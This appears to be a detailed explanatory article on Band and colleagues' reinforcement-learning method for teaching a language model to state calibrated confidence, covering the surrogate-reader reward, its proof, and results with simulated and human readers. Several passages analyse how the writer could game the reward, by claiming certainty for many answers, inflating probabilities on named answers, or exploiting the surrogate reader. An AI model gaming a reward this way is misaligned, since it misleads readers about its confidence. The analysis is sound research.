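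2. Claude 2 reads the eight paragraphs and condenses them into one, wording each claim according to how often it appeared. *Treasure Island* gets "about a 75% chance". If all eight paragraphs call the boy Jim Hawkins, the summary states that as certain. Some of the confidence statements are numbers and others are phrases.
3. The researchers fine-tune Llama 2 7B on 10,000 requests paired with their summaries. The model now has to produce the summary from the request alone, without seeing the eight paragraphs.

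To predict the "75%" in a summary, the model must rely on whatever in its internal state correlates with giving the same answer in six of eight samples. After fine-tuning, it can express in one paragraph what previously took eight samples and a larger model. The idea comes from self-consistency, an earlier method for short answers that samples many answers to one question and uses the share that agree as the model's confidence.

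Eight samples give only a rough estimate. If the model's real rate for *Treasure Island* is 75%, the share of the eight paragraphs that give that answer has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. An answer that the model gives 5% of the time will be missing from all eight paragraphs about two-thirds of the time. Much of this noise should average out over 10,000 requests.

The other weakness is that frequency measures how consistent the model is and doesn't directly measure whether it is right. More data doesn't fix this. A model that always confuses Hiram Percy Maxim with his father will credit the son with inventing the machine gun in all eight paragraphs, and the summary will state this as certain. Summary distillation never uses the correct answer. Reinforcement learning is the first stage that gives the model information about which of its claims are true.

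### Building a cheap reader

Band and colleagues reward a paragraph using the forecast of a simulated reader. This reader is Claude 2, prompted once to list the answers the paragraph offers to the question and again to assign them probabilities. Reinforcement learning ran for 1,500 steps with a batch size of 512, which comes to about 768,000 paragraphs if each step used one batch of new text. Sending all of those to Claude would have been slow and expensive, so Band and colleagues trained a surrogate reader, made up of smaller models, to imitate its forecasts.

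The surrogate couldn't be an ordinary classifier. A classifier has a fixed list of labels. It computes a score for each one, and a function called *softmax* exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that they become probabilities summing to one. The possible answers to an open question include every string of finite length, so there is no list to add up. Band and colleagues split the job between two models:

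- **ExtractAnswers** takes the question and the paragraph and writes out the candidate answers, separated by semicolons. It is a fine-tuned version of RedPajama 3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Band and colleagues would otherwise have used a 7-billion-parameter model, but it wouldn't have fitted in the memory of their eight graphics processors alongside everything else that PPO needs.
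- **ForecastProbs** takes the question, the paragraph and one candidate answer, and returns a number between 0 and 1. It has 7 billion parameters and starts as a copy of the writer after summary distillation.

For the *Treasure Island* paragraph, ExtractAnswers might list the three books. ForecastProbs would then run once for each book and return, say, 0.75, 0.15 and 0.05. Any answer missing from the list gets a probability of zero.

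Claude supplied the training data for both ExtractAnswers and ForecastProbs. The fine-tuned writer produced a paragraph for each of the 20,000 questions set aside for this, and Claude made a forecast from each paragraph. Claude's list of answers became a training example for ExtractAnswers, and each answer on the list, with the probability Claude gave it, became an example for ForecastProbs. Band and colleagues added one more ForecastProbs example per paragraph, pairing the true answer with the probability Claude's forecast gave it, even if that was zero. Without these, ForecastProbs would have been trained only on answers that the paragraph mentions and might never have learned to give a low probability to an answer the paragraph leaves out, which matters because the reward depends on the probability of the true answer.

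Band and colleagues argue that a small model can serve as the surrogate reader because reading isn't fundamentally hard. If a paragraph gives three books with a percentage for each, the reader only has to copy the percentages. A phrase like "I'm fairly sure" is less explicit, and the surrogate can only reproduce Claude's interpretation of it.

### Asking the reader to forget what it knows

The prompts tell Claude to ignore what it already knows about the answer. If it used its own knowledge, it would presumably give *Treasure Island* a probability of nearly 100% regardless of the paragraph. Good and bad paragraphs would then earn the same reward, so the writer couldn't learn which were better. Band and colleagues gave their human readers the same instruction because they were interested in people who rely heavily on the model.

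This simplifies the writer's task, because a reader with no views of her own has no reason to discount a stated 75%, so the honest number also scores best. Training doesn't include the sceptic who moves every probability halfway to 50% and so rewards exaggeration. But real readers already know some things. Someone who remembers that Tom Sawyer lives on the Mississippi may rule out his book as a story about a ship, and her forecast will differ from the one the writer trained on.

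Instructing Claude to ignore the answer also can't guarantee that it will. If Claude assigns correct answers slightly more probability than the text warrants, ForecastProbs will learn to do the same wherever it can recognise the correct answer, and the reward will partly measure the surrogate's own knowledge. The effect is probably small when a paragraph states percentages outright, and larger when it lists several books without saying which is most likely.

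### Probabilities that don't sum to one

ForecastProbs assigns a probability to each answer separately, so the probabilities don't have to sum to one. If the reward were only the logarithm of the probability on the true answer, the writer could exploit this by stating that the book is certainly *Treasure Island*, certainly *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* and certainly *Tom Sawyer*. If ForecastProbs assigned each book 100% based on these statements, the writer would receive the highest possible score, ln 1 = 0, whenever any of the three was right.

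The reward therefore includes a penalty:

R = ln f_y − λ |1 − Z| + C

Here f_y is the surrogate's probability for the true answer, Z is the sum of its probabilities over all answers, and λ and C are constants that Band and colleagues both set to 5. The floor of 0.0001 on f_y keeps the logarithm from falling below −9.21. If the surrogate gives three books 100% each, Z is 3 and the penalty is 10 points.

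Band and colleagues prove that with λ above 1 the reward is strictly proper even for forecasts that don't sum to one. Let p be the true probabilities and q any other forecast, with sum Z. On average, q earns less than p by

Σ p_y ln(p_y / q_y) + λ |1 − Z|.

The constant C has cancelled. We need to show that this shortfall is always positive. When Z is 1, the penalty is zero and the claim is just the strict propriety of the ordinary logarithmic score. For other values of Z, a standard result called the log-sum inequality shows that the first term is at least −ln Z. In other words, a forecast that sums to Z can beat the true probabilities by at most ln Z on the logarithmic part, and it does so by multiplying each of them by Z. The shortfall is therefore at least

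λ |1 − Z| − ln Z.

If Z is below 1, then −ln Z is positive and so is the penalty. If Z is above 1, inflation gains at most ln Z and costs λ(Z − 1). Since ln Z is always smaller than Z − 1 in that range, the cost is larger than the gain. (The same argument works when λ is exactly 1.)

If the true probabilities are 75%, 15% and 10%, inflating them all by a fifth gives 90%, 18% and 12%, which sum to 1.2. Whichever answer is right, the logarithmic part rises by ln 1.2, or 0.18. With λ = 5 the penalty is 5 × 0.2 = 1, so the writer loses 0.82. With λ = 0.5 the penalty would be only 0.1, and inflating the probabilities would gain the writer 0.08. Band and colleagues report that in practice the surrogate's forecasts came to sum to one.

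### Answers the writer can't name

The proof assumes that a forecast can put probability on any answer, but a real writer can put probability only on answers that it names. The theorem doesn't cover the incentive this gives the writer to be overconfident.

Suppose the writer has one candidate answer to an obscure question, with a 30% chance of being right, and can't think of another. The remaining 70% belongs to answers it can't name, and leaving that probability unassigned adds nothing to the reward. Whenever one of those answers is correct, the logarithmic part is −9.21 regardless of what the writer said about its candidate. If the writer honestly says "30%", the surrogate's probabilities sum to 0.3, the penalty is 3.5, and the average reward is −5.31. If it says "100%", the average reward is −1.45. Without the penalty, the honest statement would still do worse, averaging −1.81.

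A writer with several candidate answers does best by listing them and scaling up their chances to add up to 100%. If three candidates have chances of 40%, 24% and 16%, and the answer is something else in the other 20% of cases, the best percentages to state are 50, 30 and 20. The exaggeration is small when the list nearly always includes the correct answer but severe when it seldom does, so it is probably a problem mainly on hard questions.

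Several of the trained writer's published paragraphs, such as those about Maxim's inventions and the Tay-Sachs gene, split the full 100% among named answers. The *Treasure Island* paragraph is an exception, since it reserves 5% for "another book". Splitting the full 100% fits the incentive, but Claude's summaries may have done the same, because eight sampled paragraphs that each name an answer also account for 100% between them.

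If the reward also counted "something else" as an answer, correct whenever the true answer isn't on the list, 30% would be the best forecast for the writer with one candidate. But the writer would get a higher reward by naming no candidates, because "something else" would then have a probability of 100% and always be correct. Damani and colleagues' logarithmic reward has a similar flaw, since it can reward a model for giving an answer that is wrong by the model's own estimate. Band and colleagues' reward at least pushes the writer to name every plausible answer it can, and a reader can use those answers even if the percentages are somewhat too high.

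### The reinforcement learning run

The fine-tuned writer generates a paragraph for each of the 40,000 requests set aside for reinforcement learning, at a temperature of 0.7, and the surrogate reads it. If the surrogate takes the *Treasure Island* paragraph as giving 75%, 15% and 5% to the three books and ignores "another book", the sum is 0.95 and the reward is ln 0.75 − 0.25 + 5 = 4.46. If the answer had been *Tom Sawyer*, the reward would have been 1.75. PPO raises the probability of paragraphs that score better than expected.

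The surrogate learned to read from paragraphs by the fine-tuned writer, so its forecasts are less trustworthy on text of any other kind. The writer could earn more by drifting towards wording that the surrogate misreads. It might, for instance, list several books vaguely enough that ForecastProbs falls back on its own knowledge and picks the right one, which would raise the reward without telling a human reader anything. Band and colleagues guard against such drift with a KL penalty. From each reward they subtract

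0.1 × ln( π_RL(z | q) / π_SFT(z | q) ),

where π_RL(z | q) is the probability that the current writer produces paragraph z in response to request q, and π_SFT(z | q) is the same probability for the writer as it was after summary distillation. A paragraph that has become about 22,000 times more likely costs one point. That sounds lenient, but in a paragraph of 150 tokens it amounts to making each token about 7% more likely. The writer gains one point from raising the reader's probability on the true answer from 25% to 68%, so it can afford to change a few important numbers and has less reason to rewrite everything else. Band and colleagues tried a wide range of coefficients before settling on 0.1.

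The purpose of the constant C is less clear. Adding 5 to every reward can't change which paragraph scores best, and the theorem holds for any value of C. Band and colleagues say that C reduces reward hacking, but the paper doesn't explain why. It may be because some PPO programs give a fixed penalty, such as −1, to text that breaks off before the end. Without C, all ordinary rewards are zero or negative, and a paragraph that gives the true answer a probability below 37% earns less than −1. When a finished paragraph was likely to score that badly, the model could earn more by breaking off. With C at 5, a paragraph earns a positive reward if it gives the true answer a probability above about 0.7% and its probabilities sum to one, so breaking off would seldom earn more.

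Another possible explanation involves the value model, a part of PPO that predicts the reward so that training can respond to the difference between the actual and predicted reward. If its predictions start near zero and every reward is negative, the first updates make whatever the writer has just written less likely, even if the text is good. Starting with mostly positive rewards would avoid this. Under either explanation, C would correct for how PPO works in practice and have no bearing on calibration itself.

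If every step used 512 new paragraphs, the full run went through the 40,000 requests about 19 times. The writer could then memorise answers, so the reward on training questions could keep rising while calibration on new questions got worse. Band and colleagues therefore needed questions outside the training set to decide when to stop.

Band and colleagues saved a copy of the writer every 20 steps and measured the reward the surrogate gave each copy on 1,000 questions outside the training set. They took the five copies with the highest reward and had the simulated reader, Claude, make forecasts from the paragraphs those copies wrote for another 1,000 questions. They chose the copy with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) as the final writer.

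This selection guards against memorisation and against exploiting the surrogate, since a copy that had learned to exploit the surrogate would still have to do well with Claude. It may also have limited the overconfidence about unnamed answers, because ECE penalises a stated 50% that is right only 40% of the time. But ECE is an odd choice for a method built on proper scoring rules, because a writer that always expresses the same confidence can have a perfect ECE. All five candidates had already earned high rewards, so a copy that uninformative was unlikely to be among them, but the rule could still prefer a candidate whose confidence separates right from wrong answers less well. Band and colleagues reject the logarithmic score for evaluation because it becomes infinite when a reader gives the true answer a probability of zero. The Brier score doesn't have that problem, and they could also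 have kept the logarithmic score by applying the floor of 0.0001 from training.

### One question for each paragraph

The final writer gives a 75% chance that the book is *Treasure Island*, by Robert Louis Stevenson, 15% that it is *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, 5% that it is *Tom Sawyer* and 5% that it is another book. It then writes that it believes the boy is called Jim Hawkins and hides from pirates. It describes itself as "confident" that his adventures involve a search for buried treasure and "certain" that generations of readers have loved the story.

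The reward depends on the reader's answer to one question, so only the first set of claims directly affects it. If the boy's name were wrong, the reward would be the same unless the name changed the reader's mind about the book. When a paragraph scores better than expected, PPO raises the probability of all its text, including any false remarks. Errors unrelated to the answer should appear about as often in paragraphs that score well as in those that score badly. Over many paragraphs, the increases and decreases in their probability roughly cancel, so the writer doesn't learn to avoid them.

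The side claims can still benefit indirectly. Summary distillation trained the writer model to attach confidence to every claim, and the KL penalty preserves much of that. If further training corrects overconfidence in the main answers, it may also make the side claims more cautious, since the same weights produce both. That would help if the side claims were equally overconfident, but would add needless hedging if their wording already conveyed the right confidence.

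The reward also doesn't require the claims in a paragraph to agree with one another. In its paragraph on GTPases, the writer gave the correct answer, the Rag GTPases, only 10%, but the next sentence expressed the belief that amino acids activate the growth pathway by binding to Rag GTPases. An attentive reader would suspect that 10% was too low. When the surrogate copies the stated percentages, the conflict doesn't affect the reward.

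If the reader were asked several questions about each paragraph, more of its claims would directly affect the reward. But TriviaQA only supplies the answer to the question behind each request, so someone would have to write questions about the paragraph's other claims and look up the answers. Band and colleagues instead left those claims unscored in training, then used biographies to check whether the writer had learned to hedge such claims too.

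## Results on question answering, with simulated and human readers

Band and colleagues tested their writer on four sets of questions that were not in its training data. The first has 11,313 questions from TriviaQA, which also supplied the training questions. The second has 10,638 clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which Claude 2 rewrote as direct questions. SciQ has 13,679 science questions by crowdworkers, at levels from elementary school to introductory college courses. BioASQ has 1,515 questions by biomedical experts. The writer had trained only on general knowledge, so SciQ and BioASQ test whether its hedging carries over to technical subjects.

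Each test follows the same steps as training, except that the simulated reader, Claude 2, makes the forecasts instead of the surrogate. The answer with the highest probability counts as the reader's answer, and that probability is the reader's confidence. Claude then judges whether this answer means the same as the reference answer. For SciQ and BioASQ, Band and colleagues used the stronger Claude 3 Opus as the judge, because one answer may contain "HER2-negative" and the other the receptor's full name. A paragraph that offers no answer counts as wrong with 100% confidence. Reader ECE compares confidence with accuracy in 20 bins.

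### The models in the comparison

The final writer had trained on 40,000 questions with known answers, which might have improved it regardless of the reward. Band and colleagues therefore built a *factuality baseline* from the same base model and questions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 10,000 paragraphs that the model had written from a prompt with eight fact-checked examples. Then they ran PPO on the same 40,000 questions, but with a reward model that predicted whether a paragraph gave the correct answer. This reward does not depend on how confident the paragraph sounds, and the resulting model states its answers without hedging.

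A flat statement contains no probability to extract, so Band and colleagues assigned a confidence of 1 to every paragraph from a model that wasn't trained or prompted to hedge. All its forecasts then fall in one bin, and its ECE is simply one minus its accuracy. The factuality baseline got 63.3% of TriviaQA questions right, which makes its ECE 0.367. That number adds nothing to the accuracy figure, and almost any sensible hedging will beat it. The more informative comparisons are with models that express uncertainty but haven't been through decision-based RL:

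- *Llama 2 with summary examples* is the untrained base model, with eight requests and Claude's summaries of its own sampled answers in the prompt.
- *The distilled model* is the writer after summary distillation.
- *Direct summaries* come from sampling eight paragraphs for each test request and having Claude condense them. The simulated reader reads the summary itself.
- *GPT-4 asked for probabilities* has an instruction to mark uncertain claims with a probability.
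- *GPT-4 with summary examples* has eight summaries of GPT-4's own sampled answers in the prompt.

Each cell below gives accuracy followed by reader ECE.

| Model | TriviaQA | Jeopardy | SciQ | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality baseline | 63.3%, 0.367 | 64.1%, 0.359 | 56.1%, 0.439 | 38.0%, 0.620 |
| Llama 2 with summary examples | 61.4%, 0.257 | 60.9%, 0.254 | 54.8%, 0.324 | 38.2%, 0.476 |
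| Distilled model | 61.0%, 0.166 | 62.5%, 0.162 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 38.5%, 0.389 |
| Final model | 64.7%, 0.108 | 65.7%, 0.088 | 56.9%, 0.213 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
| Direct summaries | 63.7%, 0.112 | 64.5%, 0.104 | 57.9%, 0.295 | 40.4%, 0.374 |
| GPT-4 asked for probabilities | 77.7%, 0.212 | 78.0%, 0.207 | 68.5%, 0.304 | 62.3%, 0.356 |
| GPT-4 with summary examples | 80.4%, 0.119 | 80.3%, 0.130 | 70.5%, 0.225 | 61.4%, 0.281 |

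The final model was at least as accurate as the factuality baseline on all four sets. The differences were small, about one point or less except on the two trivia sets, so it is safest to conclude only that learning to hedge did not reduce accuracy.

Decision-based RL improved both the accuracy and the ECE of the distilled model, but higher accuracy can itself lower ECE. If a reader is overconfident at every level, each additional correct answer narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even when the hedging stays the same. On TriviaQA accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points and ECE fell by 5.8, so better answers could account for about two-thirds of the fall. On the technical sets accuracy rose too little to explain much of the fall, which came mostly from the model claiming less. Accuracy on SciQ rose by 2 points while ECE fell by 10, and accuracy on BioASQ hardly moved while ECE fell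 by almost 5.

The comparison with direct summaries also depends on the subject. On TriviaQA the 95% intervals for ECE overlap (0.101 to 0.117 for the final model, 0.105 to 0.120 for the summaries), so there is no good evidence that either is better calibrated. Equal calibration would still be useful, because the final model writes one paragraph, while each summary requires eight and a call to Claude. On SciQ and BioASQ the final model's ECE was lower and the intervals are well apart. This is probably because the summaries reflect only how often the samples agree, whereas reinforcement learning used the correct answers. That training may have led the model to allow for being wrong more often than its consistency suggests, and a general adjustment of that kind would carry over from trivia to science.

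Prompting alone substantially improved GPT-4's calibration on TriviaQA. When asked to give probabilities, it had an ECE of 0.212, only slightly better than the 0.223 it would have had by claiming complete certainty about the same answers. With eight summaries as examples, its ECE fell to 0.119. GPT-4 could evidently express its uncertainty in a paragraph once it had examples to follow, but Llama 2 7B still had an ECE of 0.257 with the same kind of prompt.

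Band and colleagues conclude from the GPT-4 comparison that a small model with weak knowledge can be well calibrated. The trivia results support this, although GPT-4 was tested on only 1,000 questions from each of the three larger sets, and chance differences within bins inflate ECE more in small samples. Even with similar ECEs, a reader's top answer was right about 80% of the time with GPT-4 and 65% with the final model, so most people would choose GPT-4.

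### Calibration on unfamiliar subjects

The final model's ECE roughly doubled from TriviaQA to SciQ and more than tripled on BioASQ. The reader's average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE, so the sum of the published accuracy and ECE is an upper limit on it. The last column below gives the ECE of a hypothetical writer that gives the same top answers, always with 65% confidence, which is about the final model's accuracy on TriviaQA.

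| Test set | Accuracy | Reader ECE | Highest possible average confidence | ECE with a constant 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.7% | 0.108 | 75.5% | 0.00 |
| Jeopardy | 65.7% | 0.088 | 74.5% | 0.01 |
| SciQ | 56.9% | 0.213 | 78.2% | 0.08 |
| BioASQ | 38.9% | 0.342 | 73.1% | 0.26 |

Average confidence reaches the ceiling when the reader is overconfident at every level, and it was probably near the ceiling on SciQ and BioASQ, where the errors are so large. If so, the reader was about as confident on biomedical questions as on trivia, though accuracy had fallen from 65% to 39%. A reader who relied on the biomedical paragraphs would have expected to be wrong on about 27% of the questions but been wrong on 61%. With the factuality baseline, the reader would have expected no errors and been wrong on 62%. The training therefore helped, but the writer's hedging seems to have stayed near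 the level that suited trivia.

The reward encourages the writer to divide the full 100% among the answers it names, which exaggerates confidence most on hard questions. This may have contributed to the ECE. But a writer that had not learned to lower its confidence to match its limited knowledge of biomedicine would produce the same ECE. Checking how often the correct answer was missing from the paragraph could separate the two causes.

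Some of the measured error on SciQ may come from the questions. Band and colleagues used this multiple-choice set without the choices, so a question may have several defensible answers but only one in the key. GPT-4's accuracy was about ten points lower on these school and college questions than on trivia, which would be odd if the marking were reliable. In one published SciQ paragraph, the writer also split its confidence between names for the same thing. Asked for the term for elements with properties of both metals and nonmetals, it gave 70% to "metalloids", 20% to "semimetals" and 10% to "semiconductors". Chemists have used the first two as synonyms. The key has "metalloids", so the reader's answer was right and her 70% confidence was too low.

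### What ECE leaves out

The imaginary writer that always uses 65% has a lower ECE than the final model on all four test sets. Like the flat writer in the earlier example, it never helps a reader tell a good answer from a bad one, so ECE alone can't show that the training worked.

Band and colleagues anticipated this objection and published *reliability diagrams*, which plot the average confidence in each bin against the accuracy in that bin. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and a writer that always says 65% produces a single point. On TriviaQA, the final model's points cover a wide range of confidence and lie close to the diagonal. The reader's answers were therefore right more often when the paragraph expressed more confidence, and the low ECE didn't come from expressing the same confidence every time.

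The paper has no single measure that combines the two properties. It reports no Brier score, logarithmic score or AUROC. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), which trains a small model on mathematics problems with rewards from a language-model judge, reports both proper scores (Brier and logarithmic). It also reports ECE but never uses it to choose between methods.

The published figures limit what some of the missing Brier scores could be, counting only the reader's top answer. The factuality baseline always has a confidence of 1, so it is penalised 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. Its Brier score on TriviaQA is therefore 0.367, the same as its ECE. Ignoring small differences within bins, the final model's Brier score is uncertainty plus miscalibration minus discrimination. Uncertainty is 0.647 × 0.353 = 0.228. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence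 and accuracy, so it can't be larger than the average gap, 0.108. The final model's score is therefore at most 0.34, which is better than the factuality baseline's even if discrimination is zero.

To beat a writer that always states 65%, which would score 0.228 on TriviaQA, the final model's accuracy has to vary enough between confidence levels. The average squared gap between its confidence and accuracy is at least the square of the average gap, or 0.012. To make up for that, accuracy would have to vary with a standard deviation of at least 11 percentage points, which the reliability diagram makes easy to believe. On BioASQ the same calculation requires at least 22 points, because the final model's miscalibration is so much worse than the constant writer's. That is a lot of variation for a writer that is right 39% of the time, and a reader of its biomedical paragraphs would quite possibly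 have scored better by replacing every stated probability with 65%.

### The human readers

To check that the writer hadn't learned wording that works only on Claude, Band and colleagues had people read some of the TriviaQA paragraphs.

Band and colleagues began with 117 crowdworkers, who each read three paragraphs about a single question. Thirty-two gave the expected responses and took a second test of about an hour. The 15 with the best results did the main task. Five of these had perfect scores on the hour-long test but then agreed poorly with Claude, with a Cohen's kappa below 0.40. (*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is complete agreement.) Band and colleagues stopped working with those five and discarded their labels. The results cover 1,008 questions, each with one paragraph from the factuality baseline, one from the distilled model and one from the final model.

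For each paragraph, the worker saw the question and its correct answer. She reported the probability of the top answer according to the paragraph, and whether that answer was correct. Her instructions were to take the text literally and, as with Claude, to ignore what she already knew.

| Model | Accuracy, human readers | ECE, human readers (95% interval) | ECE, simulated reader |
|---|---|---|---|
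| Factuality baseline | 59.6% | 0.404 (0.374 to 0.434) | 0.367 |
| Distilled model | 57.4% | 0.163 (0.135 to 0.192) | 0.166 |
| Final model | 60.1% | 0.116 (0.091 to 0.145) | 0.108 |

People and Claude ranked the three models in the same order and produced similar calibration errors for the two that hedge. Accuracy was about four points lower with people for all three models, either because these 1,008 questions were harder or because people marked more strictly. The baseline's ECE is again exactly one minus its accuracy, as expected if people took its paragraphs as certain. This supports assigning it a confidence of 1.

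Band and colleagues also cite a correlation of 0.993 between that fixed confidence of 1 and people's readings of the baseline. An ordinary correlation with a constant is undefined, so they may have calculated some other measure of agreement. The ECE is better evidence than this correlation.

For the final model, people's confidence correlated at 0.626 with Claude's and at 0.886 with other people's. The second correlation comes from only 5% of the sample, or roughly 50 paragraphs per model, but its 95% interval would run from about 0.81 to 0.93, well above 0.626. So people interpreted the paragraphs more like one another than like Claude. Agreement with Claude would presumably have been lower if the five rejected workers had stayed. People and Claude agreed better on whether the top answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.739.

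Two published paragraphs suggest where such disagreements could come from. The final model wrote that it was "certain" the planet was Jupiter when asked which planet the Galileo probe entered in 1995, and readers are unlikely to take that as 60%. It wrote "I believe a tanager is a type of bird" when asked what kind of creature a tanager is. One reader could take this as 75% and another as a polite yes.

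Two readers can disagree this much and both have a low ECE because ECE compares averages over many paragraphs. If one reader takes "I believe" as 70% and another takes it as 85%, each can still be roughly right about the large groups of questions that make up the bins. The human study shows that the final model was about as well calibrated for these people as for Claude, which the correlation alone could not have shown.

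### Extracting a probability and believing it

The study provides good evidence that careful people can find the final model's stated confidence and that these probabilities are fairly well calibrated. Much of the model's hedging is in plain percentages, which readers mostly just have to copy.

The study doesn't test whether people come to believe the number, because the workers could see the correct answer and so weren't forecasting. They needed it to mark the top answer right or wrong, but it could also influence how they read a vague phrase. Someone who knows that a tanager is a bird may read more confidence into "I believe" than someone who doesn't. That would raise confidence on correct answers and make the writer's hedging seem to separate correct answers from incorrect ones better than it does. The study could have avoided this by showing workers the answer only after they recorded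 a probability.

Telling participants to read literally removes most of the other ways they might depart from the text. Outside the study, a reader may distrust the machine and lower a stated 75% to 60%, treat the first name in the list as the answer, or draw on her own knowledge of the subject. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that exaggerated confidence can improve people's final predictions, which suggests that such adjustments are large enough to matter. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) also reports that individuals differ substantially in how they perceive hedged language, and a group screened for giving the expected response can't represent that variety.

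The screening used only unambiguous examples, where the authors agreed on the right response. That makes sense as a test of attention, and the main sample did include ambiguous paragraphs. The later exclusion of five workers, whose kappa with Claude was below 0.40, is harder to assess. Such a low kappa from someone who had just passed an hour-long test probably indicates carelessness, particularly if it concerned correctness, which is easy to judge with the answer on the screen. But the study was meant to test whether people read the text as Claude does, and dropping people for disagreeing with Claude biases the result towards agreement. It would have been better to drop workers for disagreeing with one another, or to report the results with and without the five.

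The ten people left are also too few to tell us much about how the average reader would respond. The intervals in the table are narrow enough to separate the hedging models from the factuality baseline, but if they come from resampling questions, as is usual, they don't reflect how much the results might have differed with another ten readers.

A test of readers' beliefs would show people a question and a paragraph, keep the answer hidden, ask for their own probability and pay them by a proper scoring rule. A second group could answer the same questions without the paragraph. The difference between the groups' scores would measure how much the paragraph helped, including the effect of people's trust in it or suspicion of it. Band and colleagues' theory is about forecasts of this kind, and the test would use the same text as their study.

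### Since 2024

Llama 2, Claude 2 and the version of GPT-4 in these tests all date from 2023, and far more capable models have replaced them. A model that never hedges would match the final model's ECE on TriviaQA if it answered 89% of the questions correctly. A current model might well reach that accuracy, so a new experiment would need questions that the model often gets wrong.

Band and colleagues released their code and prompts, and their Stanford group hosts the final model publicly as tatsu-lab's *linguistic calibration lc rl wdiff*, so anyone with suitable hardware can rerun the original tests. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the reader-forecast reward on a newer model. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a review of ways to get language models to state their uncertainty, lists several methods that change the training signal, but of these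 only Band and colleagues' method uses a reward from a surrogate reader. The results in this section therefore come from one model with 7 billion parameters and one set of training questions. It's unknown whether the gain over summary distillation would be larger or smaller for a model that already hedges well when prompted.

Most related work scores something other than a reader's forecast. Damani and colleagues apply the Brier score to the confidence a model states in its own answer. *LoVeC* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to attach a confidence score to each statement in a long answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) aims for wording that matches the model's own confidence, which may be wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rewrites only the hedges in a finished answer,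 choosing phrases by the range of confidence that a group of language models assigns to them.

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* questions whether models should give hedged answers, because these are often hard to use in later tasks. Its method instead makes a claim less specific when the model is unsure. A model that can't choose between 1949 and 1951 as a birth year could say "around 1950" with no hedge. This works for dates and places, where a broader answer still tells the reader something. In the example of the boy in the apple barrel, the broader answer would be something like "a classic adventure story", and a reader who wants the title is better off being told there is a 75% chance that it's *Treasure Island*.

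## Results on biographies, claim by claim

On the question sets, a paragraph could score well by getting its trivia answer right, even if everything else in it was wrong. Band and colleagues also ran a test that counted every factual claim. They asked each model for a one-paragraph biography of each of 500 people, then checked how confident each claim sounded and whether it was true. The writer hadn't trained on biographies, and its reinforcement learning had scored only one question per text, so the test shows whether it hedges sensibly on claims that the reward never covered.

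### Checking a biography with FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed the checking method. They judge atomic claims, short statements of one fact each, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it didn't. The automated version has three steps:

1. A language model splits the biography into atomic claims. "Byrne is a British engineer" becomes "Byrne is British" and "Byrne is an engineer".
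2. A search program retrieves passages from Wikipedia that bear on each claim.
3. A language model reads the passages and judges the claim true or false.

A biography's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. Min and colleagues average this share over the biographies a model agreed to write. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, describes the score as all supported claims divided by all claims. Band and colleagues also pool the claims, so a long biography counts for more than a short one.

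The score weights every claim equally, however trivial, and does not penalize omitted facts. A model can therefore raise its score by writing less or by refusing to write about obscure people. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims next to the score, but Band and colleagues' table of biography results includes neither.

In ChatGPT's biographies, the share of claims that human annotators found to be supported fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Claims near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the beginning, a difference that would not show up in a test based on short answers.

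Min and colleagues report that their automated score came within two percentage points of the human one, but only when they chose the best version of the checker for each model. In the version closest to Band and colleagues', ChatGPT judges the claims using retrieved passages. Its scores were too high for all three models that people had checked, by 5.1, 6.8 and 0.8 points, mostly because it accepted claims that Wikipedia didn't support. Band and colleagues replaced ChatGPT with Claude 2 and don't report how well its verdicts on biographies agree with people's. If Claude 2 also accepted too many unsupported claims, the writer was more overconfident than the published figures suggest.

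### From wording to a number

FActScore ignores confidence, so Band and colleagues added a step. Claude 2 first removes subjective claims, such as "renowned", and then assigns a probability to each remaining claim. If the text gives a percentage, Claude copies it. For phrases, its prompt includes a table from a 1990 study in which Thomas Wallsten collected people's interpretations:

| Phrase | Probability |
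|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 0.05 |
| Doubtful, improbable | 0.10 |
| Unlikely | 0.15 |
| Possible | 0.30 |
| Tossup | 0.50 |
| Good chance | 0.65 |
| Likely, probable | 0.75 |
| Almost certain | 0.95 |

The writer seldom uses the phrases in the table. Its published biographies use "I believe", "I am confident", "I am fairly certain" and "I am uncertain whether", none of which is in the table, so Claude has to guess their values from the phrases listed there.

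To show how the scoring works, the table below lists nine claims from the final model's biography of Rory Byrne, a South African who was chief designer of Formula 1 cars at Benetton and later at Ferrari. The split into claims, the reading of "I believe" as 75% and the verdicts are illustrative, not the output of Band and colleagues' system. The last column is the confidence minus the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

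| Claim | Wording | Confidence | Verdict | Confidence minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrne is an engineer | "I believe" | 0.75 | True | −0.25 |
| Byrne is British | "I believe" | 0.75 | False | +0.75 |
| He was chief designer at Ferrari | 75% | 0.75 | True | −0.25 |
| He was chief designer at McLaren | 75% | 0.75 | False | +0.75 |
| He designed cars for Williams | 50% | 0.50 | False | +0.50 |
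| He designed cars for Benetton | 50% | 0.50 | True | −0.50 |
| He designed cars for Lotus | 50% | 0.50 | False | +0.50 |
| He won the Loeb Award | 90% | 0.90 | False | +0.90 |
| His designs helped teams succeed | No hedge | 1.00 | True | 0 |

To get the ECE, we add up the last column within each confidence level, add the absolute values of these totals, and divide by the number of claims. The totals are 1.0 for the claims at 75%, 0.5 for those at 50%, 0.9 for the one at 90% and 0 for the one at 100%, so the ECE is 2.4 / 9, or 0.27. By coincidence, the final model's ECE over all 500 people is also 0.27. The correct claim about Ferrari lowers the error because it offsets part of the false claim about McLaren. In the real test, the claims at each level come from hundreds of biographies, so a true claim about one person can offset a false one about another.

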